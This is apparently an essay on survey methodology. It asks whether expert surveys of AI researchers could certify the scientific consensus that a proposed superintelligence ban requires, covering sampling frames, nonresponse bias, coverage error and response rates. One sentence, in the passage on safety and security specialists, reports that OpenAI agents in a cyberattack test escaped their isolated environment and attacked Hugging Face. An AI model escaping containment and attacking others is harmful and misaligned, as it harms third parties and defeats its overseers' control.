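# Sampling Frames and Nonresponse in Expert Surveys Meant to Certify AI Safety

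## What the ban proposal asks for and what a survey can measure

An expert survey asks people who work in a field what they believe about its unsettled questions. The best known in AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has used since 2016 to ask authors at AI conferences when they expect machines to match human abilities and how likely they think a disastrous outcome is. Researchers have so far used such surveys to describe opinion, but a campaign that began in October 2025 could give them another use. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence (roughly, AI that beats people at nearly every intellectual task) until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe. If governments adopted such a ban, someone would eventually have to find out whether scientists agreed, and a survey would be the obvious first step.

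A certification survey is a survey of experts whose result would count as evidence that the condition for lifting a ban has been met. Nobody has run one, because no such ban exists. The main obstacle is nonresponse, as ESPAI already shows. Most of the researchers AI Impacts invites do not answer (only about 10 percent did in the latest round), and their views may differ from those of the researchers who do.

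### The Statement and its two conditions

The campaign's text is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that MIT professor Max Tegmark co-founded and leads. The institute released it on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 prominent signatories, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the number of signatures later reached the tens of thousands. The signatories want a ban on building superintelligence that would stay in force until two conditions are met. Scientists would have to reach a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the public would have to be firmly in favour.

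Apart from a short paragraph of context, that is the whole text.

Pollsters already know how to test for public buy-in. The institute released a national US poll alongside the Statement. The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, reported that 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. One can dispute the question, but the pollsters were clearly trying to represent the US public, and nobody has a comparably clear definition of the scientists.

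The scientific condition is also vague. "Broad" does not specify what share of scientists must agree. "Will be done" refers to how people will actually build the system, and a researcher might believe that a careful team could build a superintelligence safely but doubt that whichever company is in the lead will. Hardin's paraphrase in the release (a ban until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable") covers only the technology and leaves out how people will build it. The definition of superintelligence also varies, from outperforming all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks" in the Statement to outperforming them on "most" in the release.

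Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposes the ban, argued against Max Tegmark in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira. Ball expects that by about 2030 a system will have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and will be better than any person at coding and legal reasoning, and he doesn't expect it to pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. Two researchers could agree with him on all of this and still give opposite answers to a survey question about "safe superintelligence", because only one of them would call that system superintelligent.

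### How anyone would establish the consensus

Neither the Statement nor its launch release gives a procedure for finding out whether the consensus exists. This seems deliberate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, wrote as thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the point was to create common knowledge of the opposition to building superintelligence under present conditions, and that the signatories were not requesting a particular detailed policy. He relays the online exchange that followed, in which Tegmark argued that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and Ball replied that child labour is much easier to restrict. Ball objected in particular to the lifting condition. He would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but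 he could not see how existing research would proceed under a ban that lasts until someone proves safety.

Tegmark came closest to describing a procedure in his debate with Ball. He would have companies take quantitative evidence of harms and benefits to independent experts who have no money at stake, as drug makers do with the US Food and Drug Administration, and those experts would approve the system or send the company away. Unlike a survey, this is a review panel whose members examine a dossier on one system. Presumably all of them give a verdict, and whoever appoints them decides whose judgment counts. One signatory, the host of another podcast, wrote in introducing the same debate for Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* that he might reluctantly accept a drug-style regulator. He thought the fact that this is the go-to analogy supports Ball's point about how hard it will be to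 turn the petition into effective policy.

People who draft treaties have worked out in detail how a ban would operate but have written much less about how it would end. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wrote a full model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A conference paper of the same name, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions but leaves the details open. One is "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", meaning methods for making an artificial superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intend. Another is a research field with a years-long record of solving such problems. The treaty's articles on governance, revision and duration contain no test for that consensus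 either. The agreement has unlimited duration, and an Executive Council can amend it and convenes a review conference every three years. In those articles, "consensus" means agreement among the members of the Executive Council, which at first are the United States and China.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that the exit from such agreements has received little attention. He reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for when the whole treaty lapses. As one possible mechanism, he suggests that the signatory states appoint a council of AI safety experts and require its approval before relaxing the limits. The states would still have to decide what to ask the council. They could ask for an overall forecast, such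 as the likelihood of human extinction over 25 years with and without the agreement, or they could give it a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and wait for solutions.

Finke suggests a survey as groundwork, in which researchers would ask experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which remedies look promising. He expects the answers to be contradictory for now, with no clear majority. So nobody has worked out a proposal for certification by survey. The case for considering it is that "broad scientific consensus", read literally, is a claim about how opinion is distributed among many people, and the votes of a dozen appointees are weak evidence for that.

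### From target population to respondents

If a government tested the claim with a survey, several steps would separate the people whose opinion matters from the people whose answers are recorded, and each step could introduce an error.

The target population is all the people whose judgment the survey should represent. For a certification survey that might be everyone with real expertise in how advanced AI systems work and fail. No register of such people exists, so the organisers need a substitute: the sampling frame, which is the actual list from which they invite people, such as the authors at six AI venues in one year. Where the list and the population differ, there is coverage error. A safety researcher at a company that publishes little belongs to the population and is missing from the list; a student who made the figures for one computer vision paper may be on it by mistake. The lists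 one could use differ enormously in length. In their notes to the model treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. (They wanted to know how many people a research ban would have to keep track of, but a pollster faces the same numbers.)

The organisers can then invite everyone on the frame or draw a sample. In a probability sample, everyone on the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and this lets statisticians work out how far the sample's average is likely to stray from the frame's average by luck of the draw. That is sampling error. When n people drawn at random from a much longer list all answer a yes-or-no question, and a share p of them say yes, the usual 95 percent margin is about

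1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The organisers need four times as many respondents to halve the margin of error. If they invite the whole frame and everyone answers, there is no sampling error.

The last step is from the people invited to the respondents, who are the people who answer. Unit nonresponse is when an invited person gives no answers at all, and item nonresponse is when a respondent skips a question. The response rate is the share of eligible invited people who answer, so it depends on, for example, whether a researcher whose email address no longer works counts as invited. If the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, the result has nonresponse bias.

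To argue that many experts are worried, Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They accurately attribute this view to "survey respondents". Readers can easily forget that the share among all AI researchers also depends on the views of those who didn't reply.

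### What silence does to the result

The size of nonresponse bias follows from simple arithmetic. Treat everyone on the invitation list as having an opinion, whether or not they share it, and write r for the response rate. The true average is then

true mean = r × (respondents' mean) + (1 − r) × (nonrespondents' mean)

The organisers see only the respondents' mean. Subtract the true mean from it and what remains is the error:

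bias = (1 − r) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

Suppose a survey invites 10,000 researchers and 2,000 answer. Of those who answer, 1,600 say that superintelligence will be safe, so the survey shows 80 percent agreement. If 4,800 (60 percent) of the 8,000 who do not answer would have said the same, then 6,400 of the 10,000 hold that view, or 64 percent. The survey result is 16 points too high, which matches the formula: 0.8 × (80 − 60) = 16.

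A bigger survey doesn't help. The table keeps the 20 percent response rate and the same two groups, and varies only the number of people the organisers invite at random from a much longer list.

| People invited | Answers | Agreement in the survey | Sampling margin | True agreement | Nonresponse bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 200 | 80% | ±5.5 points | 64% | 16 points |
| 4,000 | 800 | 80% | ±2.8 points | 64% | 16 points |
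| 16,000 | 3,200 | 80% | ±1.4 points | 64% | 16 points |

In the last row the organisers would announce 80 percent, give or take 1.4, and be wrong by more than ten times their stated margin. (The answers in any real survey would also scatter a little around 80; the table shows the expected value.)

A person's response propensity is the probability that they will answer an invitation. In the example, 25 percent of the researchers who think superintelligence will be safe reply (1,600 of 6,400), compared with 11 percent of the others (400 of 3,600). Ordinary differences in free time, trust in the organisers, or patience with the question could produce these rates. Such differences could also make the others more likely to reply, in which case the survey would understate agreement.

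A low response rate therefore does not prove bias. If nonrespondents hold the same views as respondents, the second factor is zero and the only harm from a 10 percent response rate is a smaller sample. Raising the rate shrinks the first factor, so at 60 percent, with the same 20-point gap, the bias falls to 8 points. But the gap may change as more people respond, since those who answer after a third reminder may differ from both the early respondents and those who never answer. The organisers cannot compute the bias from their own data because they don't know the nonrespondents' mean. If they assume nothing about it, they can conclude only that true agreement in this example lies between 16 and 96 percent (the worst-case bounds).

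### Why certifying is harder than describing

Someone who only wants to describe opinion can often tolerate a 16-point error, because "Most researchers think it will be safe" is true at both 80 and 64 percent. Organisers can also learn from repeating a biased survey, because the trend will be about right if the bias stays roughly constant.

Suppose a treaty defines broad consensus as 75 percent agreement (a hypothetical figure, since the Statement gives none). The ban would be lifted if the survey found 80 percent agreement but not if it found 64 percent. An error of that size barely matters when a survey only describes opinion, but here it would reverse the decision, and the margin of sampling error would not reveal it.

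The survey's organisers can declare a consensus that does not exist or miss one that does. Supporters of a ban consider the first error far worse. In the notes to the model treaty, Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", whereas a missed consensus delays the benefits until somebody runs a better survey. Ball would weigh the two errors differently. He fears that regulation would deprive the world of "a lot of wonderful possibilities", and he put the probability of doom at 0.01 percent, though he later wrote, as Cognitive Revolution notes, that he had made the number up on the spot. If he is right, that is a reason for governments to reject the consensus condition when they negotiate the ban, not to write it into law and then test for it loosely.

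A best estimate is enough to describe expert opinion, but to certify agreement, the organisers have to show that it clears the threshold even after a generous allowance for sampling error, coverage error and nonresponse bias. Tegmark's nuclear reactor example sets a similar standard, since the company has to demonstrate before construction starts that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Ball replied that regulators generally don't ask anyone to prove a negative, and that aircraft makers instead make affirmative statements about parts and subsystems. His point also applies to survey organisers, who cannot prove that the researchers who didn't respond agree. But they can work out how much those researchers' views would have to differ from respondents' to overturn the result, and then collect evidence on whether they differ that much.

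Ball raises another difficulty that would remain even with a 100 percent response rate. He thinks nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it in a constrained setting, and under a ban only some specially sanctioned group could do that. Most people on any broad sampling frame would then be judging work they had not seen. A survey measures what people believe, and the beliefs of thousands of researchers about an experiment may add little to the report of the few dozen who ran it.

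The stakes would also change who answers, since filling in ESPAI does not change any law and this survey could. Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into satisfying a lifting condition, whatever it was meant to require, and expects that others may spend resources on keeping the agreement in place after safe development has become possible. If the condition were a survey result, the easy way to do either would be to influence who responds. An employer could give its staff an hour off to fill in the form, or a campaign group could tell its supporters to boycott it. Both would widen the gap between respondents and nonrespondents, so even good evidence that nonresponse did little harm in a survey like ESPAI would not carry over to one that could end a ban.

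## Deciding whose judgment counts and listing those people

Before the organisers of a certification survey could invite anyone, they would have to decide which scientists the Statement's "scientific consensus" refers to, and that choice can change the result substantially. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56 percent of the AI experts it surveyed had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reported 33 percent among AI practitioners. Either figure could be reported as the view of AI experts. The choice of experts probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The public was also less favourable in the newer survey (10 percent, against 17 percent in Pew's), so the wording or the date presumably mattered too.

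### Who could count as an expert

In the Statement, "scientific" suggests scientists in general, "safely and controllably" suggests people who study how AI systems fail, and "will be done" suggests people who know how AI companies work in practice. A government would probably consider four groups: researchers who publish machine learning papers, specialists in AI safety and security, staff of the frontier laboratories (the companies that build the most capable models), and scientists in other fields.

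Machine learning authors are the obvious starting point, because peer reviewers have already vetted their work and the organisers don't have to judge each person's expertise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports ESPAI's 2023 round, argues that these researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses about its future. It also warns that the respondents are experts in AI research and, as far as Grace and colleagues know, have no unusual skill at forecasting.

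Few of these authors have studied the dangers in depth. AI Impacts asked the 2023 respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3 percent picked the top answer, which described the subject as a particular interest. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, cites that figure as evidence that safety researchers are too few to drive the results. That figure would be a weakness in a certification survey, because about nine in ten of the people certifying safety would have no particular interest in the subject.

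People also choose their field, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Academic habits could bias results the other way. An academic writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that AI researchers in universities are still a bit more cautious than others about speculating, a habit the field learned when its early promises failed. A cautious academic might decline to say whether superintelligence will be safe. If the ban's threshold is a share of all respondents, every such answer counts against lifting the ban.

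Safety and security specialists have studied the question the survey asks. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was running through a cyberattack test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. A security engineer is better placed than a computer vision researcher to say whether a company could have contained them. The objection to surveying only these specialists is that many people go into AI safety because they are already worried, so their answers would partly reflect why they chose the job. They also have a stake in the answer, since funders would have less reason to pay for safety research once everyone agreed that the problem was solved.

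Laboratory staff know things that outsiders can't, because they work with models before release. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from laboratories and universities, held in August and September 2025. One of the most common concerns was that AI would speed up progress out of public view. If it does, outside researchers will be judging systems that the companies have already surpassed.

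But laboratory staff draw salaries, and often hold shares, whose value depends on the work continuing, which is why Tegmark wants experts with no financial stake to do the approving. Some staff acknowledge this conflict. SMARTmania describes a series of video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

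The interviews also show that not everyone paid by an AI laboratory is reassuring about the risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10 percent, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked there and at OpenAI, put it at about half. Nanda said he would quit if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Resignations like his would distort a list of current employees by removing some of the most worried people. A frame of everyone who has worked at a laboratory in, say, the past three years would include them.

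Scientists in other fields are the most independent of the four groups, and "scientific consensus", taken literally, includes them. But most would be repeating what they had heard. A mathematician can say what AI has done to mathematics, but she has no special knowledge of whether a company can control a system smarter than its staff. A broad panel is better suited to questions about harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate something anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. Its 272 participants judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to turn catastrophic within five years (for example, by killing over a million people). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that the panel came from 37 countries and included policy advisers, technologists, governance specialists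 and two employees of an Australian bank, as well as AI researchers. People like these can say which parts of society are exposed, but few of them could evaluate a proof that a control method works.

None of the four groups has both close knowledge and independence, which is the main argument for surveying more than one. But organisers can only survey people they can list, and so far a ready-made list exists only for the machine learning authors.

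### How AI Impacts built the ESPAI list

For the 2023 round, the AI Impacts team collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They then looked for email addresses in those papers, in other AI publications and elsewhere. Grace and colleagues report the count at each step.

| Step | People or addresses | Share of names |
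| --- | --- | --- |
| Names from the six venues | about 21,800 | 100% |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Addresses that bounced or failed | 1,607 | 7% |
| Addresses that worked | 18,459 | 85% |

In 2023 the team wrote to every address without sampling, and 2,778 people replied, or 15 percent of those with working addresses. In 2022 it had used a probability sample, writing to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before.

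This frame is valuable because someone else could rebuild it. AI Impacts contrasts its approach with "less transparent judgments of expertise or organic spread", and transparency matters more when a law depends on the answer. Nobody can join the list by volunteering, and an organiser with an agenda can't quietly drop a critic who has published in a qualifying venue.

The rule still excludes people, some by accident. About 3,300 of the names, or 15 percent, never led to a working address. Addresses often stop working when people change employers, so the people lost probably include a fair number of doctoral students who had since taken jobs at companies.

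In the peer-reviewed version of the same paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared respondents from the four venues added in 2023 with those from the original two and found that they held similar opinions. This is good evidence that adding or removing a machine learning venue makes little difference, but weak evidence about people who publish elsewhere or not at all. For example, none of the six is a computer security venue, so security specialists are invited only if they also publish in machine learning.

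The list is also always somewhat out of date. People qualified for the 2024 round by publishing in 2023, AI Impacts invited them in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. In that time, a researcher could have entered AI safety and become a leading figure without ever being eligible.

### People invited by mistake

A frame can also contain people who don't belong on it. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 round sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, again for authors at the six venues, and received 2,052 responses. The team then removed 472 respondents, 23 percent of the total, whom it had invited by mistake. That left the 1,580 in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

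Portfolio does not explain how the mistakes happened. They most likely happened when names were matched to addresses, because many researchers share a name and a search can easily turn up the wrong person. If the people invited by mistake were as likely to reply as the others, about 4,600 of the 19,874 invitations went to the wrong person. If they were less likely to reply, which seems plausible for people with no connection to the venues, the number was higher.

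In a certification survey, such mistakes could decide the outcome. Suppose that 72 percent of the 1,580 genuine authors say superintelligence will be safe, and 90 percent of the 472 others do. Counting all 2,052 answers would give 76 percent, above the hypothetical 75 percent threshold used earlier, even though the genuine authors fall short of it. The organisers would therefore need to settle how to identify mistaken invitations before they saw any answers, because anyone who chose which responses to discard afterwards would also be deciding whether the ban ends.

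Organisers can remove people who don't belong in the sample, because those people reply and their identities can be checked, but people missing from the list send no replies to check. Portfolio reports the survey team's warning that its sample does not represent the whole AI industry and that researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues that supply the names. Industry authors who are invited may also be less likely to accept, which is a separate problem. As these companies publish less, the ESPAI frame loses more of the people who build the most advanced systems, even though its rule stays the same.

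### How other surveys chose their experts

Pew also drew its list from AI conferences, using those held in 2023 and 2024, but it included presenters as well as authors and surveyed only people in the United States. Including presenters probably brings in more people who build products and write few papers. The national limit is sensible for a report about American opinion, but it would make a survey unsuitable for a treaty whose first two council members are the United States and China.

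For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute picked people it considered leading experts among computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists, rather than writing to everyone on a list. It returns to the same people with new questions. Picking people individually lets the institute include laboratory staff on purpose, which ESPAI can't do. But the panellists had no known chance of selection, so no formula can estimate a larger group's average from the panel's. Portfolio notes that the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories.

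A panel's figure is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23 percent. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report presented this figure as a plain probability until a critic called titotal objected and the institute corrected it. The experts were forecasting the opinion of a particular set of people, and the right answer could have been different with other people on the panel.

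In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey, which AI Impacts describes in its FAQ as an inferior rival to ESPAI. It had 53 percent more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 round but a response rate of 4 percent, which implies that roughly 100,000 people were invited, about five times as many as for ESPAI. AI Impacts complains that the researchers selected the population themselves in a non-transparent way and apparently excluded 20 percent of completed surveys.

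The first complaint is serious if it is accurate, because readers need to know who was eligible to know whom the results describe. The second is weaker now, because AI Impacts later excluded 23 percent of its own 2024 responses. Excluding many people is fine if the rule is clear and the organisers apply it to everybody.

Half of ESPAI's 2024 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. But in another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, evidently O'Donovan's, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words, according to Portfolio. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written for RAI UK by a member of that survey's team, concludes that researchers' worries are more varied and more immediate than talk of extinction suggests. Portfolio points out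 that the results are compatible, because someone can take a small chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about other things day to day. The surveys differed in both their populations and their questions, so nobody can say how much of the contrast came from the choice of people.

### Why letters and press polls cannot give a share

An open letter can't show what share of experts agree with it, because it doesn't record how many considered signing. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and many prominent researchers signed it. Suppose that a letter has 500 signatures from AI researchers. They might be half of the 1,000 who considered signing or 1 percent of 50,000. The letter doesn't record disagreement, or distinguish people who refused to sign from people who never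 heard of it. The tens of thousands of signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence have the same limitation, and an opposing letter with as many signatures would not show that opinion was evenly split.

A letter with a few well-known signatures can still refute a universal claim, such as the claim that no serious scientist fears extinction from AI. Grace makes a similar argument for ESPAI, that even unreliable guesses disprove the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. A certification survey has to show that few people disagree, which is harder, and collecting the names of those who agree can't show that.

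The denominator in a small press poll is often whoever the journalists managed to reach. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly two thirds thought a major threat to humanity within five years was plausible, and that 30.4 percent found it very credible if AI becomes able to improve itself. The article does not describe how Cybernews chose the 103. The margin-of-error formula gives about 9 points either way for the 30.4 percent figure, but that margin is meaningless unless the researchers were drawn at random from a list.

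*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) surveyed young mathematicians with a questionnaire that also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats. It describes the result as an informal temperature check and cautions against treating it as rigorous data collection. According to SMARTmania, Palisade also acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented.

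*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large the effect of self-selection can be. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered a question adapted from ESPAI's 2023 round about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers ESPAI surveyed. Part of the difference may come from slight changes to the question, a different answer format and the two years between the surveys. Even so, an organiser who treated that audience as a sample of informed opinion would have greatly overestimated the probability the researchers gave.

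### What missing laboratory staff do to the result

Coverage error can be calculated in the same way as nonresponse bias. Suppose that 20,000 authors are on the list, that every one of them answers, and that 80 percent say superintelligence will be safe. Another 2,000 people work at frontier laboratories and have published nothing in the chosen venues, so they are not on the list, and 40 percent of them would say it will be safe. Then 16,000 authors and 800 laboratory staff agree, which is 16,800 out of 22,000, or 76.4 percent. The survey's 80 percent is 3.6 points too high:

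coverage error = (share of the population not listed) × (listed mean − unlisted mean) = (2,000 / 22,000) × (80 − 40) = 3.6

The overall figure barely moves because the missing group is small. With more people missing, the error grows.

| Laboratory staff not on the list | True agreement | Coverage error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 78.1% | 1.9 points |
| 2,000 | 76.4% | 3.6 points |
| 5,000 | 72.0% | 8.0 points |

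The last row uses Scher and colleagues' figure for all technical researchers at the top AI companies. Some of those people publish, so this is close to the worst case. At a 75 percent threshold, the result would be wrong once about 2,900 people were missing.

In the middle row, the ban would end under its own terms, because 76.4 percent is above 75. Yet 1,200 of the 2,000 people who work most closely with the systems would not have said that superintelligence will be safe, and no one would have asked them. A government would presumably want to know this before acting, whatever the total.

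The 40 percent is invented, and nobody knows whether laboratory staff are more or less worried than other researchers. There is some evidence that they think differently, since Field and colleagues found in 25 interviews that academic researchers were more sceptical than laboratory researchers that AI could lead to explosive growth. The sample is too small to measure how wide the divide is, but the finding is a reason not to assume that authors' views represent those of laboratory staff.

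### Combining several lists

The remedy is a second list, of laboratory staff, but it is hard to get. The technical reports that companies publish with new models sometimes name hundreds of contributors, which gives a partial list. The companies hold the full list, and any company that disliked the likely answers could leave names off. If a ban required governments to keep track of the researchers it restricted, as Scher and colleagues expect, the register they made for enforcement could also serve as a sampling frame.

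Some people would then be on both lists. Organisers can match the lists before drawing the sample and delete the duplicates, which works if the names and addresses are good, though the 2024 round shows that they may not be. Or they can leave the lists as they are, find out which respondents were on both, and correct for their two chances of selection.

The correction weights each respondent by the number of people they represent, which is 1 divided by their chance of selection. Suppose the organisers draw one in 10 names from the author list and one in four from the laboratory list. Someone on both lists is left out only if both draws miss them, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Their chance of selection is therefore 0.325, and their weight is 1 / 0.325, or about 3.1.

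| Group | People | Selected | Weight | Agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author list only | 19,000 | 1,900 | 10 | 80% |
| Both lists | 1,000 | 325 | 3.1 | 60% |
| Laboratory list only | 3,000 | 750 | 4 | 40% |

If everyone selected answers, 2,015 of the 2,975 respondents agree, or 68 percent. That figure is too low because the organisers deliberately selected laboratory staff at a higher rate. Weighting the answers to correct for this gives 17,000 out of 23,000 people, or 74 percent. Selecting more laboratory staff was still worth it because it makes the result for that group more precise. The group's sampling margin is about 3.5 points with 750 answers, compared with about 5.5 points with the 300 that a one-in-10 draw would have produced.

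Weighting each group to its true size gives every person one vote. That is a decision about whose judgment counts, and statisticians can't settle whether it is the right one. In this example the laboratory-only group makes up 13 percent of the population, and even if all 3,000 of its members disagreed, the overall figure would fall by only about 5 points. A government that thought laboratory staff and authors deserved an equal say as groups could average the groups' results instead, and it would get a much lower figure from the same answers.

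Organisers can make that choice visible by reporting each group's results separately alongside the total. Readers who think money has compromised the laboratories, or that the authors are out of touch, can then look at the other group's answers. Organisers should name the groups before sending the first invitation, because anyone who divides respondents afterwards by country, seniority, employer and subfield will eventually find a group that agrees with them.

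## Getting the invited researchers to answer

It has become harder to get AI researchers to answer surveys. About a fifth of the authors ESPAI contacted answered its first round, in 2016, but only about a tenth answered the 2024 round. These percentages depend on the method used, because organisers can calculate several response rates from one set of answers.

### How to calculate a response rate

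The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, publishes the usual formulas in a manual called *Standard Definitions*. Organisers sort everyone on the list into people who answered, eligible people who did not, and people whose eligibility is unknown. Anyone known to be ineligible drops out. The rate that AAPOR calls RR2 is

RR2 = answers / (answers + eligible people who did not answer + people of unknown eligibility)

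RR1 has the same denominator but counts only complete questionnaires as answers.

The response rate for ESPAI's 2023 round depends heavily on the denominator. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people, and 2,650 of them finished the survey.

| Who goes in the denominator | People | Rate, all answers | Rate, finished only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses that worked | 18,459 | 15.0% | 14.4% |
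| All addresses contacted | 20,066 | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| All names collected | about 21,800 | 12.7% | 12.2% |

The published response rate of 15 percent leaves out roughly 3,300 authors without a working email address. They were eligible because they had published in a qualifying venue, so under RR2 they stay in the denominator. An organiser could instead treat them as missing from the frame and include them in the coverage error. Either method is fine, as long as one of the two calculations includes them.

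The 2024 figure is harder to pin down because of the mistaken invitations. The 10 percent in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) counts the 472 replies that the team later discarded, and nobody knows how many of the 17,822 people who stayed silent were also the wrong people. AAPOR's RR4 deals with this by multiplying the cases of unknown eligibility by e, the estimated share of them who are eligible:

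RR4 = answers / (answers + eligible people who did not answer + e × people of unknown eligibility)

With the 1,580 genuine answers on top, the result depends heavily on the guess.

| Assumption about the silent 17,822 | e | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All were genuine authors | 1.00 | 8.1% |
| Same mix as the people who replied | 0.77 | 10.3% |
| People invited by mistake were half as likely to reply as authors | 0.61 | 12.7% |

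AAPOR expects organisers to explain how they arrived at e. For a certification survey, they should also choose the method before fieldwork begins, because a treaty that required a minimum response rate would give someone a reason to pick a convenient value.

### How the rates have fallen

The table compares the ESPAI rounds with O'Donovan and colleagues' survey and an earlier one, which Baobao Zhang and colleagues sent in 2019 to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The organisers or AI Impacts reported the response rates.

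| Survey | People invited | Answers | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI 2016 | about 1,600 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | roughly 100,000 | about 4,250 | 4% |

The rates fall in every row, but this is not good evidence of a steady loss of goodwill, partly because low rates are not new. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of computational linguists that drew 327 participants from a target population of 6,323. That is about 5 percent, compared with 17 percent for ESPAI in the same year.

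The apparent drop in the response rate between 2022 and 2023 also depends on what counts as a response. In 2022, only 536 of the 738 respondents (73 percent) finished the survey, compared with 95 percent in 2023. If we count only finished questionnaires, the rate rose from about 12 percent to 14 percent. The most likely reason is that the 2023 team paid participants, though nobody has tested this.

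The lists have grown, too, which may have lowered the response rate. A longer list probably includes more people at the edges of the field, who care less about its future, and organisers can spend less effort on each person. The shorter deadline may also have mattered, though all of these explanations are guesses. The 2022 survey stayed open from 12 June to 3 August, whereas most people in 2023 got their invitation on 15 October and had until the 24th, so anyone who spent those nine days travelling or finishing a paper could have missed it.

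None of this explains the fall in the response rate from 15 to 10 percent, because the 2023 and 2024 lists were about the same length and came from the same six venues. Mistaken invitations may account for some of the fall, as the table of e values suggests, though if the 2023 list contained similar mistakes, its rate is uncertain in the same way. The rate may also have fallen because many authors received a nearly identical survey for the second time in 14 months, because the invitations went out in December, close to NeurIPS and the holidays, or because researchers' inboxes were fuller. I know of no experiment that separates these possible causes, and organisers would need one before promising a government a particular response rate.

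Having a conference send the survey might solve the problem of wrong and dead addresses, because everyone who submits a paper has to give a current one. In 2021 NeurIPS surveyed its submitting authors, more than 23,000 people, about their papers' chances of acceptance. The same year ICML and EC, a much smaller conference on economics and computation, asked reviewers in an anonymous survey whether they had looked up their assigned papers online. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2022 that about half of EC's 190 reviewers answered, but only about 14 percent of ICML's more than 5,000 did. Sending the survey through a conference evidently doesn't guarantee a high response rate in a large community.

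### Whether 15 percent is normal

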